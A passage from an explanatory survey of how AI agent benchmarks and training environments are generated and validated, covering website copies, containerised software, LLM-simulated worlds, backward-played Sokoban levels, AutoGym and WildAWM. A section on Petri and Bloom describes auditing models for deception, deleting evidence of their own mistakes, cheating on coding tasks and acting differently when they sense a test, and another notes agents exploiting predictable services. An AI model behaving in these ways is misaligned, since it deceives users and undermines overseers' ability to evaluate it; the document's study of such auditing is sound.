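The format and coverage checks are thorough. For example, the validator rejects a task if its scoring rules require an action that its safety rules forbid. It also checks that the agent has a tool for every requested action and that every requested object appears in the data, the instruction or the scoring rules.

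The feasibility check, a single language model call, is much weaker. It looks for obvious impossibilities, such as an instruction to fetch tomorrow's emails, but no script or agent attempts the task. In one example that Li and colleagues print, the agent must restore a corrupted database from its journal, a file that records recent changes. But the only file supplied is a text file with instructions and details about the database, so there appears to be no database to restore. The task would have passed the format check because the file named in the instruction exists.

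The services are also simpler than real ones. They don't require the agent to log in, and outside events don't change their data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn to exploit this predictability and then fail with real services. ClawEnvKit makes the services less predictable by adding random errors and delays, but it doesn't fix the random seed, so two agents that start from identical data can encounter different failures.

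### Copies of real websites

An agent tested on a real website might place an order or disturb other users. The site may also block automated visitors, and the tester cannot reset it. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent based on GPT-5.2 build working copies of 149 sites.

The coding agent sees screenshots of a site and writes a program and database that imitate it. It then operates the copy through a browser to find and fix faults. Screenshots show how a site looks but not how it works internally, so the coding agent has to invent the rest.

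It also writes a toolkit that lets other programs query the copy's database directly. A language model uses this toolkit to write a validation program for each task. For example, one task is to find the name and price of the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio. The validation program searches the Columbus listings, sorts them by price and returns the first. This shows that the question has an answer and supplies that answer to the verifier.

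However, the validation program doesn't use the website as an agent would, so it can miss a broken sort button if the database contains the right listing. Carrying out the solution through a browser would reveal such faults. Four graduate students tested a sample of the copies and found that navigation and forms always worked, but filters worked only 88% of the time and search 81%. They judged 90% of the tasks executable.

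The students also judged that the verifier was correct in only 76% of cases. They examined just 30 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. Most of the errors came from the reset program, which filled the database with random data but didn't always use the same random seed, so the cheapest apartment could change while the stored answer stayed the same. Chae and colleagues found that rerunning the validation programs reliably detects and corrects this. A builder could also avoid the problem by saving a copy of the database and restoring it before every rollout.

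### Existing software in containers

If a program's code is public, an environment can use the program itself instead of imitating it. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) uses open-source projects to build tests for software-engineering tools. A researcher writes a specification, such as a request for real bugs in Java programs, each with a test that exposes the bug.

A language model first writes a construction plan and turns the specification into precise search rules. For example, it might define a "popular" project as one with at least 100 stars on GitHub. Search agents then look for suitable cases, and construction agents build them according to the plan.

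One case was a change to a Java project, described as "Fix bug with observation identifier becoming too long". The programmer had changed the program and added a test. The construction agent separated the two so that it could combine the old program with the new test. The test has to fail on the old program and pass once the programmer's fix is added. That fix serves as the reference solution, so the construction agent doesn't have to write one.

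After each stage of construction, BenchMeUp copies the files into a new container and runs everything again. This step was essential, because 108 of the 198 cases that the agents eventually completed had failed at least once in the new container. Most often, they failed because the build relied on something left over in the agent's own container. In the parcel company, the equivalent would be a solution that works only because an earlier run had already unlocked the archive.

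Bouzenia and Pradel asked BenchMeUp for 50 cases of each of four kinds: bugs to repair, reported problems to reproduce, programs to speed up and code-quality warnings to fix. Its search agents found 639 candidates. Its construction agents tried 332 and completed 198, of which 196 passed the final packaging test. Bouzenia and Pradel checked all 198 against the specification and the expected results, and 180 (91%) met every criterion. Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, received the same specifications and delivered 200 cases, but only 10 met every criterion. Both systems used the same model for construction, although BenchMeUp used a stronger one for searching and planning.

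Running the reference solution again in a new container shows that a case is reproducible, but not that it tests the right thing. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 cases by hand and found three invalid. In one, the test checked a part of the program unrelated to the reported problem. In the other two, the construction agent had written its own description of the problem instead of using the original.

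Using real software has two other drawbacks. First, some finished cases became unusable because files they needed to download had disappeared or versions of an installation program were incompatible. Saving the complete container prevents much of this. Second, the solutions are public, so models may have been trained on them. Most of the cases about reproducing reported problems come from changes made in 2026, which reduces this risk for models trained earlier but not for later ones.

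BenchMeUp took an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 to build each case. The time appears to be elapsed time with four construction agents working in parallel, because the set of code-quality warnings used its full allowance of 48 hours to produce 48 cases and has a recorded construction time of 60 minutes per case. If so, the agents' total working time would be several times higher.

### Comparing the costs

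The systems report their costs in different units, because one world can serve many tasks. Dividing by the number of tasks makes them easier to compare:

| System | Reported cost | Tasks | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoEnv | $4.12 per theme, or $6.34 per surviving world | About 10 levels per world | $0.64 |
| Agent World Model | $57.09 per 100 worlds | 10 per world | $0.06 |
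| ClawEnvKit | $80 in total | 1,040 | $0.08 |
| Recreated websites | $3.60 per site | About 50 per site | $0.07 |
| BenchMeUp | $0.79 per case | 1 per case | $0.79 |

Building a website takes 83.5 minutes and costs more than six times as much as building one of Agent World Model's worlds, but each site serves five times as many tasks. ClawEnvKit is cheap partly because it started with services other people had built, and the $80 doesn't include their work. BenchMeUp costs more because, for each task, it has to find a suitable case and get somebody else's software running.

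Faulty tasks raise these costs somewhat. If the recreated websites' two kinds of fault are independent, about 68% of the tasks are both executable and correctly scored (0.90 × 0.76), at about 11 cents each. The 180 BenchMeUp cases that met every criterion cost about 87 cents each. None of these figures include having a person check each task, which costs far more.

### Worlds that a language model simulates

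In a simulated world, the agent types a command and a second language model writes what a real computer would have displayed, so the world's services and database need no code. A tester can describe a hospital, a bank or a research laboratory in a paragraph and start testing at once. Running the tests takes extra compute, however, because the simulator has to generate a response to every action in every rollout.

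Suppose a language model simulates the parcel company. The agent opens the policy memo and reads that deliveries may be 15 minutes late. When it opens the memo again 20 commands later, the simulator may have changed the limit to 10 minutes. Or the agent may enter 80% in the report, read the report back and find an empty cell. It is then unclear whether the agent completed the task, because there is no actual report to check.

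A simulator like this cannot be used to certify that a task is solvable, because solvability depends on the world having definite rules for what each action does. Those rules can involve randomness, as long as the probabilities are fixed. When a simulator contradicts itself, the same run can contain evidence both that the agent succeeded and that it failed.

A simulator can also hide a broken task by inventing what the task is missing. If the generator left out the policy memo, a real file system would report that the file doesn't exist. A language model simulating the file system may instead invent a memo, including a lateness limit, when the agent looks for one. The agent then finishes the report, but its success shows only that the simulator supplied the missing memo on that run.

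A builder can make contradictions less likely by giving the simulator a fixed list of files and their contents. Ruling out contradictions would require a program that stores the files and carries out the agent's changes, but then a language model would no longer be simulating the world.

Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters for training. They trained agents of three sizes in Agent World Model's coded worlds, and trained others on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating the responses. On three outside benchmarks, the agents trained in the coded worlds had higher overall scores in all nine comparisons and always beat the untrained model. Training with simulated responses raised the score in four cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in four. This fits the view that agents learn less from inconsistent worlds, although the experiment didn't measure how often GPT-5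 contradicted itself.

Simulated worlds are more useful for testing how a model behaves than for testing whether it succeeds. If a tester wants to know whether a model will delete evidence of its own mistake, they only need to see whether it tries, which the transcript shows. It doesn't matter whether the evidence existed as a file or whether the deletion would have worked.

Anthropic released Petri, a tool for such tests, in October 2025. An "auditor" model plays the users and invents the tools and their results. It can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach. A separate judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

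The auditor improvises, so repeated runs of the same scenario can differ in their data, their users' replies and the harness around the tested model. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that this makes runs hard to compare. If a tester changes one detail of a scenario and the model behaves differently, the cause could be that detail or something the auditor made up.

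Contradictions can also distort the judge's verdict. Suppose the auditor tells the tested model that all its software tests passed, and the model reports this to the user. If the auditor later produces a log showing two failures, the model's honest report looks like a lie. A test of behaviour therefore needs a consistent record of what the model had seen when it acted, even if the task doesn't need to be solvable.

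*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a related tool, measures one chosen behaviour in more depth. A researcher specifies the behaviour, and the tool generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs and how severe it is. Its scores correlated strongly with the researchers' own judgements, and it reliably distinguished ordinary models from models deliberately made to misbehave. Averaging over many scenarios makes the result less dependent on any single improvised world, but the measured frequency still depends on which scenarios the generator tends to write.

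Later versions of Petri are designed to make the simulated worlds more convincing, because a model that realises it is being tested may behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and a classifier that checks the auditor's realism at each turn. Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, took over development (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). This version incorporates Bloom and lets users modify the auditor and the tested model's setup separately.

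An add-on called Dish puts the tested model inside a harness that people actually use. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, these harnesses include the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, with their real system prompts and tools. The harness runs in a container, but the world around it is still mostly simulated, because Dish intercepts most of the model's tool calls and the auditor makes up the results.

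Real material makes the simulation more convincing. In scenarios that tempt a model to cheat on a programming task, Anthropic gave the auditor access to real system prompts, tools and code, and the share of realism comparisons that its audits won rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. A better simulation of the computer did little to help in scenarios with very high stakes or an implausible premise, where the task itself was the main thing that seemed unrealistic.

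## Writing the solution before the task

Most generators write a task first and then look for evidence that it can be solved. A generator can avoid much of that search by choosing a solution first, building a world in which it works, and writing the task last. The clearest case is a puzzle game in which every move can be undone by another move.

### Playing a puzzle backwards

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a walled room. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck. A level is therefore unsolvable if a box starts in a corner that isn't a target.

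*Automatic making of Sokoban problems* (Murase, Matsubara and Hiraga, 1996) generated levels in the usual order, building them from templates and then checking whether a program could solve them. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same order. Its generator places the boxes, targets and player at random, runs a solver, and discards any level the solver can't solve within a fixed number of states. Every remaining level has a solution, but the limit may remove levels that are solvable but hard.

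Taylor and Parberry (2011), in *Procedural Generation of Sokoban Levels*, start with every box on a target and play backwards. A push in reverse is a pull, in which the player steps away from a box and the box follows.

Suppose a corridor has six cells in a row, with a wall at each end and a target on cell 5. The program puts the box on cell 5 and the player on cell 4. After one pull to the left, the player is on cell 3 and the box on cell 4. After another, the player is on cell 2 and the box on cell 3. This position becomes the start of the level, and the player can solve it by pushing the box right twice.

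The same reasoning applies to any level. Each pull has a legal push that undoes it, and the player can retrace any ordinary step. If a series of backward moves leads from the solved position to the starting position, undoing those moves in reverse order solves the level, so nobody has to search for a solution, however large the room is.

The argument fails if the backward moves don't exactly reverse the forward ones. *I Built a Procedural Sokoban Generator in One Day*, an undated blog post by Yurukusa, describes a program written by AI coding agents that was supposed to work backwards but kept leaving boxes stuck in corners. Yurukusa concludes that the method misses dead ends. The printed code has a simpler fault. It puts the player on the wrong side of the box, so its "backward" moves are ordinary pushes. In the corridor, it could push the box from cell 5 to cell 6, and the player would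 have to stand inside the wall to push it back. A real pull could never put the box there, because the player would have to step into the wall.

A solvable level can still be trivial, like the corridor. Taylor and Parberry therefore search for the starting position whose shortest solution is as long as possible. They measure length in "box lines", counting several pushes of one box in the same direction as one. Because the search finds the shortest solution, the level can't have a shortcut that uses fewer box lines.

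Finding this position takes much more computation than guaranteeing a solution. In rooms of 36 cells, the average time rose from 1.9 seconds with two boxes to 2.7 minutes with three, 3.4 hours with four and 26 hours with five. But *Procedural Generation of Initial States of Sokoban* (2019) reports that a backward search produced starting positions harder for a solver than those designed by human experts.

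Because it has to produce millions of levels, the generator in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explores only some of the backward moves. It scores each position by multiplying how far the boxes have moved by how often the player switched between them, and keeps the best. According to the paper, a high score doesn't guarantee a complex level.

This method also doesn't guarantee that a level can be solved within the step limit. The agents had 120 steps per level, but the backward route could be up to 300 moves long. A shorter solution may well exist, but the generator doesn't establish that one does.

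### AutoGym's blueprint

An office task has no such backward moves. Querying a table has no inverse, so builders can't start from a finished report and reverse the steps that produced it. They can still write the solution first, by deciding what the agent must find and do, and then create records that make this possible.

AutoGym, by Noronha and colleagues, calls the plan a blueprint. This is how it produced the earlier example about a manufacturer's metal suppliers:

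1. **Setting.** A language model invents a workplace and a user. The user is Marcus Caldwell, who buys metals for a manufacturer with 200 suppliers. AutoGym also draws the difficulty settings.
2. **Blueprint.** The model plans the solution: select the metal deliveries from Asia and the Pacific (APAC) for the third quarter of 2026, calculate the share that arrived on time, look up the required share and compare the two. The blueprint also contains the request, the scoring criteria and the distractors, which are misleading records or other obstacles.
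3. **Reconciliation check.** AutoGym lists every value the request leaves out, such as the required share, and checks that the planned world has a place where the agent can find it. If there is none, it adds one.
4. **World.** AutoGym creates a delivery log with 800 rows and a policy table with 200.
5. **Ground truth.** It carries out the planned calculation on the finished tables, which gives an on-time share of 81.25% (78 of 96 deliveries) against a required 90%.
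6. **Verifier.** AutoGym derives the scoring checks from these results. The agent must report the share to within one percentage point, identify the threshold and conclude that the suppliers are missing it. Further checks cover the distractors and the agent's method.
7. **Repair.** If validation finds a missing resource or an inconsistent calculation, AutoGym repairs the part responsible and rebuilds the world. An agent's failure on a valid task doesn't trigger a repair.

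If the model had planned for 80 punctual deliveries but written a table with 78, the recalculated answer would still match the table.

AutoGym's answerability rule requires the request and the accessible parts of the world to contain, between them, all the information a task needs. This excludes tasks that depend on the parcel company's locked archive. A task can still be hard because the agent has to find, filter or reconcile information.

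Even if every fact is available, the agent may have no reason to think it needs a particular one. Marcus asks only about "our APAC vendors," which Noronha and colleagues write implies the metals category. But the agents they tested saw only the request and the environment, and neither of the two tables in the example is described as containing Marcus's job. Without knowing his job, an agent could reasonably include every supplier in the region and get a different figure.

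### How a distractor can spoil the task

AutoGym's distractors are meant to mislead a careless agent while leaving a careful one able to succeed. Each depends on some detail of the finished world:

| Distractor | What could go wrong | Effect on the on-time share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight deliveries from suppliers moved out of APAC during the quarter | If nothing explains which of the two region fields counts, either choice is defensible | 75.0% to 82.7% if included |
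| Twelve deliveries labelled "Precision Metals", a retired category | If nothing says how to treat the old label, an agent could reasonably count them as metals | 72.2% to 83.3% if included |
| A second policy with an 85% threshold, for a different measure | If the wording doesn't distinguish the measures, either threshold could apply | None, but the reported threshold changes |
| A tool that returns 50 rows at a time | If the agent can't request the second page, it can't complete the calculation | 64% to 100% from the first page alone |

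The ranges depend on how many of the affected deliveries were on time, which the example doesn't specify.

An agent could fall for the first three distractors and still reach the right conclusion. Even if all 20 extra deliveries had arrived on time, the share would be 98 out of 116, or 84.5%, which is below both thresholds. Only the page limit could reverse the conclusion, and only if the first page contained no more than five of the 18 late deliveries. To detect the other mistakes, the verifier has to check the figures, but this would also fail an agent that interpreted the task in a different but reasonable way.

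For example, the verifier expects the threshold's policy type to be "on_time_delivery" and warns against "delivery_performance", but a reader could easily think delivery performance includes punctuality.

The numerical check could also miss an agent that was misled by a distractor. If six of the eight reclassified deliveries were on time, an agent that included them would get 80.8%, which is within the accepted range. AutoGym's separate check for those records would have to catch the mistake.

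A second printed task contains an error that recalculation didn't catch. A school psychologist asks which elementary schools are below an 85% target for completing evaluations on time. The row for Lincoln Heights lists 24 evaluations due, 20 completed on time and a rate of 84.6%, but 20 out of 24 is 83.3%. AutoGym calculated the stored answer from the finished table, using the incorrect rate, and got a shortfall of 0.4 points. An agent that works from the counts will find a shortfall of 1.7 points, which the verifier would reject because it allows an error of only half a point.

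### Settings for difficulty

In BenchBench, simply asking language models for harder questions produced more broken ones. AutoGym instead has four groups of settings, which the builder can change while keeping the same workplace and tools:

- **Structure.** The simplest tasks require one lookup. Intermediate tasks use several filters, a chain of lookups or a complete list of matches. The most complex combine several sources or compare groups.
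- **Skills.** A task may require arithmetic, reasoning about dates, finding an unstated rule or reporting that something doesn't exist. AutoGym checks that a task really needs the chosen skill. If the agent is supposed to collect every match, for instance, there must be more matches than fit on one page.
- **Vagueness.** A setting from 0 to 1 controls how much the request leaves out. The supplier task has a value of 0.8.
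- **Distractors.** The builder chooses how many to include and whether they involve misleading content, access restrictions or awkward tools.

Noronha and colleagues compare an easier and a harder configuration. The harder one raises the weight of the most complex structures from 20% to 50%, changes the vagueness range from 0–0.5 to 0.3–1, and allows up to ten distractors instead of five. It produced more tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed, although repair removed some that had seemed hard only because they were faulty.

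Vagueness is the riskiest of these settings. In one example, a nursing school is preparing for a visit from its accreditor, ACEN, and the task is to check a class's dropout rate. At a vagueness of 0.2, the request mentions both the class and its dropout rate. At 0.9, the request is only "Are we ready for the ACEN follow-up?"

The maximum permitted dropout rate is in a policy document, so the task can pass the reconciliation check. But "ready" might also depend on exam results or staff qualifications. AutoGym separately checks for other defensible answers, and a vaguer request leaves more of them to rule out.

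### Starting from tools or tasks

A generator can also build solutions by connecting tools. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) introduced RandomWorld, which labels every tool with the types of data it accepts and returns. For example, a tool that returns a company's name can feed one that finds a company's headquarters from its name. RandomWorld connects tools into a plan and replaces any step that doesn't contribute to the result. It then fills in the values and has GPT-4o describe the plan as a request, without showing it the intermediate results.

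The types ensure that the tools are compatible, but not that anyone would want the result. For example, one request is for a Starbucks item whose calories match an Uber driver's rating, which is 1.4.

GPT-4o may also write a request that is too vague to follow. RandomWorld checks for this by having a language model attempt the task. To make this easier, the model gets only the tools it needs, listed in the order the solution uses them, and doesn't have to log in to anything. About 60% of candidate tasks make it through the generation process. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may fail a clear task, so the check could remove the hardest tasks. A task that passes may be harder for an ordinary agent, which has to pick the right tools from a longer list.

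*ScaleEnv* (2026) first builds and tests tools and databases. It then maps which tools depend on others, selects a chain of them and adds the records that the chain needs. Next, it adds more records and distractors to expand this single route into a world with several possible solutions. Testing the tools first makes the solution less likely to depend on a broken one.

*Agent-World* (2026), a different system from Agent World Model, writes the solution first for some tasks and the request first for others. For the solution-first tasks, it builds a sequence of tool calls by walking through a graph of tools, favouring steps in which one tool needs another's output. It then runs the sequence and uses the results to refine the request. For the other tasks, a language model writes the request, then a Python script that solves it, and then a verifier.

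Starting with the request makes it easier to create tasks that involve loops, conditions and summaries of many records, which a simple chain of tools can't express. But the request may be for something the world doesn't contain, or the script may solve a slightly different problem. If a script fails to run, the language model repairs it. If it runs but calculates the wrong thing, its output becomes the stored answer, and the model uses both the script and that answer to write the verifier.

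Starting with the solution ensures that the tools and records exist for at least one working calculation. It doesn't remove this problem entirely, because the request may describe the solution badly.

Agent-World also has an agent attempt each task five times, and keeps the task if at least two runs succeed or, for tasks built from tool sequences, agree on an answer. This catches many mistakes but also removes hard tasks. A task that the agent solves 10% of the time has only about an 8% chance of passing when two successes are required.

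Some builders write the task first and then ask a language model for the shortest solution. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Ideal Instruction* for RUT-Bench, whose 1,638 test samples include vague, contradictory and impatient users. They run each solution to confirm that it reaches the expected result. Unlike Taylor and Parberry's search, running a solution doesn't rule out a shorter one.

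The stored solution also affects the scoring. To pass, an agent must reach the right final state and perform all of the solution's essential actions in a permitted order. Suppose the solution checks whether room 101 is free and then books it. An agent that lists all free rooms and then books 101 has done the same job, but fails if checking room 101 individually counts as essential. None of the 19 models tested had an overall success rate above 40%, and this rule may account for some of the failures.

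Another option is to let an agent explore before anyone sets a task. *ASTRA* (2026) describes CuES, a system that extracts tasks from records of such exploration. Since the agent has already carried out the actions, the solution can't depend on tools that only the generator has. But the agent may have found something by luck, and the request still has to give the next agent a reason to look there.

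### What running the solution proves

If a stored solution runs from the starting state and passes the verifier, at least one sequence of actions leads to an accepted outcome, and the files and tools it uses work well enough to produce that outcome. If the solution uses the agent's tools and permissions, and each of its steps counts as one agent step, it also shows that the task fits within the step limit.

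How the solution obtains its answer therefore matters. AutoGym's scoring template contains the database query behind each stored answer. Such a query can read all 96 deliveries at once, so running it wouldn't test whether the agent's tool can fetch the second page. In a version of AutoGym for cloud computing, the stored answer comes from the file that describes the world, and running the world to confirm the answer is optional. If the simulated cloud sets up a service incorrectly, the stored answer could match the file but not the world the agent sees.

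A solution can also pass because the answer key has the same error. In one RandomWorld task, the agent must subtract the year of a social media post from a recipe's rating of 2.4. The post is dated 2041, but the tool that extracts the year returns 2011, so the stored answer is −2008.6. An agent that reads the date itself and correctly answers −2038.6 fails.

*Agent-World* allows the same kind of error, because it keeps a tool that passes more than half of its tests. A tool that gives a wrong result without crashing can add that result to the answer key. Running the solution again would only reproduce the error, so catching it requires an independent calculation or a person who compares the result with the request.

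### The drawbacks of planting a solution

A generator that starts from solutions can produce only the kinds of solution it is built to plan. AutoGym uses eight basic structures, though builders can add more. *Agent-World* makes tasks harder partly by using longer chains and more steps between unrelated tools, which could make the tasks less like real work.

RandomWorld's results suggest that models can learn the style of such tasks without becoming much better at other tasks. Sullivan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on example solutions, and its score on new RandomWorld tasks with unfamiliar tools rose from 10.9% to 71.4%. It improved much less on two outside benchmarks. Its score on ToolQA's hard questions rose from 1.1% to 1.9%, and its success rate on NESTFUL, which tests chained tool calls, rose from 28% to 32%.

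Sullivan and colleagues argue that assembling tools first probably produces more complex tasks than a language model would generate by itself. This is plausible, but a longer plan doesn't always make a task harder, because there may be an easier solution that the generator didn't find.

One of RandomWorld's tasks has such a shortcut. It asks for the negative of a product's review score. The stored solution uses three tool calls to look up the score, 3.1, add it to itself to get 6.2, and subtract 6.2 from 3.1. An agent needs only the first call, because it can put a minus sign in front of the score itself.

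Shortcuts are harder to spot in an office. If the computer holds a draft of the parcel company's report with the correct figure in it, an agent can copy the figure without calculating anything. The planned solution would still run, since it never opens the draft.

Ruling out shortcuts requires searching the environment. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), AutoWebWorld makes this possible by defining a website as an explicit set of states and the moves between them. A program can then list and check the routes through the site. The approach works best when there are few states, and Taylor and Parberry's results show how quickly search time can grow even in a small puzzle.

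Changes made after the generator plans the solution can also undo the guarantee of solvability. A Sokoban level made by true backward moves is solvable, but adding a single decorative wall afterwards could block the only route. AutoGym creates much of its world after the plan, including hundreds of records and all the distractors, so there are many more opportunities to break the solution.

Noronha and colleagues generated 350 candidate tasks in each configuration. After three rounds of repair, they kept 297 from the easier configuration and 280 from the harder one. The other 15% and 20% were still unusable, even though every candidate had started from a planned solution. People then inspected all the remaining tasks. The reported cost of $2 to $5 per task with a mid-priced model doesn't include that inspection.

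## Letting agents attempt the tasks, and reading their failures

A stored solution usually comes from the same generator that planned the task, so it can rely on facts that an agent would never find. An agent attempting the task normally has only the instruction and its tools. If it succeeds and the verifier is right, the task can be done without knowing the plan. When an agent fails, the builder has to work out whether the agent, the task or the verifier caused the failure.

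### WildAWM: six attempts and five gates

*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents WildAWM, a successor to Agent World Model that accepts tasks mainly based on agents' attempts at them. WildAWM builds personal computers for 36 invented people, adding messages, files and purchases one day at a time. Every task requires the agent to use websites, the command line, and services such as messaging.

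One of the invented people is Lars Petersen, a technician who is installing a wall of screens in a sports bar and needs surge protectors. His request involves five steps:

1. Confirm in the chat history that the bar's owner has approved the order.
2. Write a script that combines a stock list, a parts list and a PDF of specifications, ranks the surge protectors and saves the ranking.
3. Sign in to a copy of Amazon and put the best one in the cart. Two products have identical specifications, so the agent has to look at the photos to find the one with a white body and a digital display.
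4. Write a note recording the choice.
5. Message Lars's assistant, Brendan, to tell him which unit it is.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, writes the task, the verifier and a reference solution, and WildAWM produces a hint from GLM-5.2's private notes. Agents then make six attempts, three of them with the hint. WildAWM draws these agents from 18 combinations of three open-weight models and six harnesses. The task must then pass five gates:

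| Gate | Requirement | Result for the surge protectors |
|---|---|---|
| Judges agree | The verifier and two LLM judges reach the same verdict on each of the six attempts | They agreed on all six |
| Starting state fails | The verifier rejects the untouched computer | All four checking scripts failed |
| At least one success | One or more attempts pass, and every successful attempt uses all three kinds of tool | One attempt with a hint passed |
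| Not too easy | At most two of the three attempts without hints pass | None passed, so the task counts as hard |
| Judge holds its verdict | A judge reaches the same verdict after hearing that the opposite is true | It kept its verdict |

At the first gate, one LLM judge reads evidence extracted from the attempt, while the other can inspect the computer's state before and after it. The judges' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because GLM-5.2 serves as both judges and also wrote the verifier. If it misunderstood Lars's request, all three verdicts could be wrong in the same way.

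The second gate removes tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. It would also remove many tasks where doing nothing is correct, such as the τ-bench requests that an agent should refuse, unless the verifier also required an explanation.

The third gate can expose impossible tasks, and it can also expose shortcuts that running the planned solution would never reveal. For example, if an agent completes the order without opening the website, the generator has to rewrite the task.

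The last gate exists because language models tend to change their answers when contradicted. A judge first assesses an attempt without seeing the earlier verdict. It is then told that an independent audit reached the opposite conclusion. The task passes if the judge defends its verdict with evidence, even if that verdict is wrong, and fails if the judge reverses its verdict and rewrites the verifier.

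When a task fails a gate, the generator receives evidence of the failure and revises the task. WildAWM accepted 341 tasks, or 53% of its candidates, which implies about 640 candidates. The accepted tasks averaged 2.5 rounds of revision, and at least half had failed the third gate before being accepted.

This process uses a lot of tokens. For each task, the generator read an average of 69.8 million tokens and wrote 1.1 million, more than 90 times what AutoBencher used in an entire run. Much of the input is probably repeated, because an agent rereads the same material at every step. Each attempt by GLM-5.2 adds about 4.1 million input tokens.

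### What the hints prove

Agents succeeded in 21.3% of attempts without hints and 45.6% of attempts with them. The gates depend on hints even more than these averages show. If the 21.3% covers only the final attempts at accepted tasks, three attempts at each of the 341 tasks gave about 218 successes without hints. The 68 tasks rated medium had exactly two each, or 136 in total, which leaves about 82 for the 273 hard tasks. Each hard task had at most one, so about 191 tasks, or 56% of the collection, passed the gates although no agent solved them without hints.

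The surge-protector task is one of these. A hint gives the agent privileged information, so a success that depends on one doesn't show that the agent could have found everything it needed without it. If a hint for the parcel company's report mentioned the 15-minute limit, an agent could pass even though the memo was missing.

Wang and colleagues later ran a stronger test with 24 agents, some of them built on Claude Opus 4.8. At least one agent solved every task, apparently without hints. This test probably covered only the 33 tasks set aside for evaluation. In the companion test with hints, all three open-weight models solved 51.5% of the tasks, which matches 17 out of 33, while no whole number of tasks out of 341 rounds to that percentage.

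GPT-6-Astra's score of about 60% also comes from those 33 tasks, with eight attempts at each. With so few tasks, its success rate on similar ones could be more than ten points higher or lower. It never solved nine of the 33, but other agents solved them, so they were probably hard rather than impossible.

Wang and colleagues tested which gates matter by removing one at a time, generating new training data and training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on it. The model averaged 22.3% on four test sets before training and 31.9% after training on data that had passed all five gates. Removing the requirement that the judges agree lowered the trained model's average to 22.6%, and removing the requirement of at least one success lowered it to 29.3%.

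This experiment measures how useful the tasks are for training, not whether they make a valid test. In their main training runs, Wang and colleagues used only successful attempts for this stage. If they did the same here, an impossible task would have contributed nothing. In a benchmark, that task would count as a failure for every model, so the gate that mattered least for training may be essential for testing.

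### How many good tasks the filter loses

Suppose a task is sound and an agent has a probability p of solving it on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is

(1 − p)^n

A builder who discards every unsolved task will lose sound tasks at these rates:

| Chance of success per attempt | 3 attempts | 6 attempts | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.7% | 73.5% | 66.3% |
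| 20% | 51.2% | 26.2% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The losses fall mainly on the hardest tasks. If a builder starts with 100 sound tasks at each of the three difficulty levels and allows six attempts, about 26 of the hardest, 74 of the middle group and 98 of the easiest remain. The hardest tasks then make up 13% of the collection instead of a third. These tasks are the most useful for comparing the best models, particularly if weaker models did the filtering.

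More attempts help, but a builder would need 59 per task to keep 95% of the tasks that an agent solves one time in twenty. At GLM-5.2's average usage per attempt, that is about 240 million input tokens per task.

Hints reduce the losses more cheaply. For a task with WildAWM's average success rates, six attempts without hints would all fail 24% of the time. With three hinted attempts, the probability falls to

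0.787³ × 0.544³ ≈ 0.08

An agent's success with hints is weaker evidence than success without them. A builder could reduce this problem by recording which tasks an agent has solved without help and treating the others as provisional.

Using several different agents also reduces the risk of discarding a solvable task because every attempt failed. Suppose agent A can never solve a particular task, perhaps because it reads images badly, while agent B solves it 40% of the time. Six attempts by A will always fail, and six by B will all fail about 5% of the time. A builder who doesn't know which agent is better and picks one at random for all six attempts will discard the task 52% of the time. With three attempts by each agent, the risk falls to 22%.

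Different agents can still share a weakness. In Wang and colleagues' evaluations, models that can't see images rely on a tool that uses another model to describe the picture. If that model gets the colour of a surge protector wrong, all the agents that rely on it are likely to choose the wrong product.

The value of p has to be the chance of success on a particular task, because an average across tasks can mislead. If GPT-6-Astra had a 60% chance on every WildAWM task, it would fail all eight attempts on only about one task in 1,500. It actually failed all eight on 9 of the 33 tasks. It solved some tasks reliably but never solved others, so further attempts at those might achieve little.

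Whether six failed attempts mean a task is probably impossible also depends on how capable the agents are. Suppose a fifth of all candidate tasks are impossible. If the agents solve sound tasks half of the time, a task still unsolved after six attempts has a 94% chance of being impossible. That chance falls to 49% if they solve sound tasks 20% of the time, and to 25% if they solve only 5%. In the last case, a builder who discards every unsolved task would lose about three sound tasks for every impossible one.

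WildAWM doesn't discard an unsolved task immediately. The generator can make it easier or look for a fault, and it keeps notes on what it learned from earlier failures. According to one note, when every attempt fails even with hints, the generator should first check whether the website saves its changes. Some sites reported success without adding anything to their database, so no agent could have passed. Looking for faults saves tasks that need a repair. But if a task is sound and merely too hard for these agents, making it easier removes the difficulty that would have made it useful.

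### Defects that look like difficulty

AutoGym's results show how much of a generated benchmark's difficulty can come from faults. Noronha and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each task eight times. They called a task hard if its average score was below 0.30 and easy if it was 0.80 or more. For the harder of their two configurations, they measured difficulty before and after three rounds of repair:

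| | Hard | Medium | Easy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 57% (about 200) | 13% (about 45) | 30% (105) | 350 |
| After repair | 39% (109) | 10% (28) | 51% (143) | 280 |

The number of hard tasks fell by about 45%, and discarding tasks can't account for all of the drop. The number of easy tasks rose by 38 even though the collection shrank by 70, so at least 38 tasks that had seemed medium or hard became easy once AutoGym repaired them.

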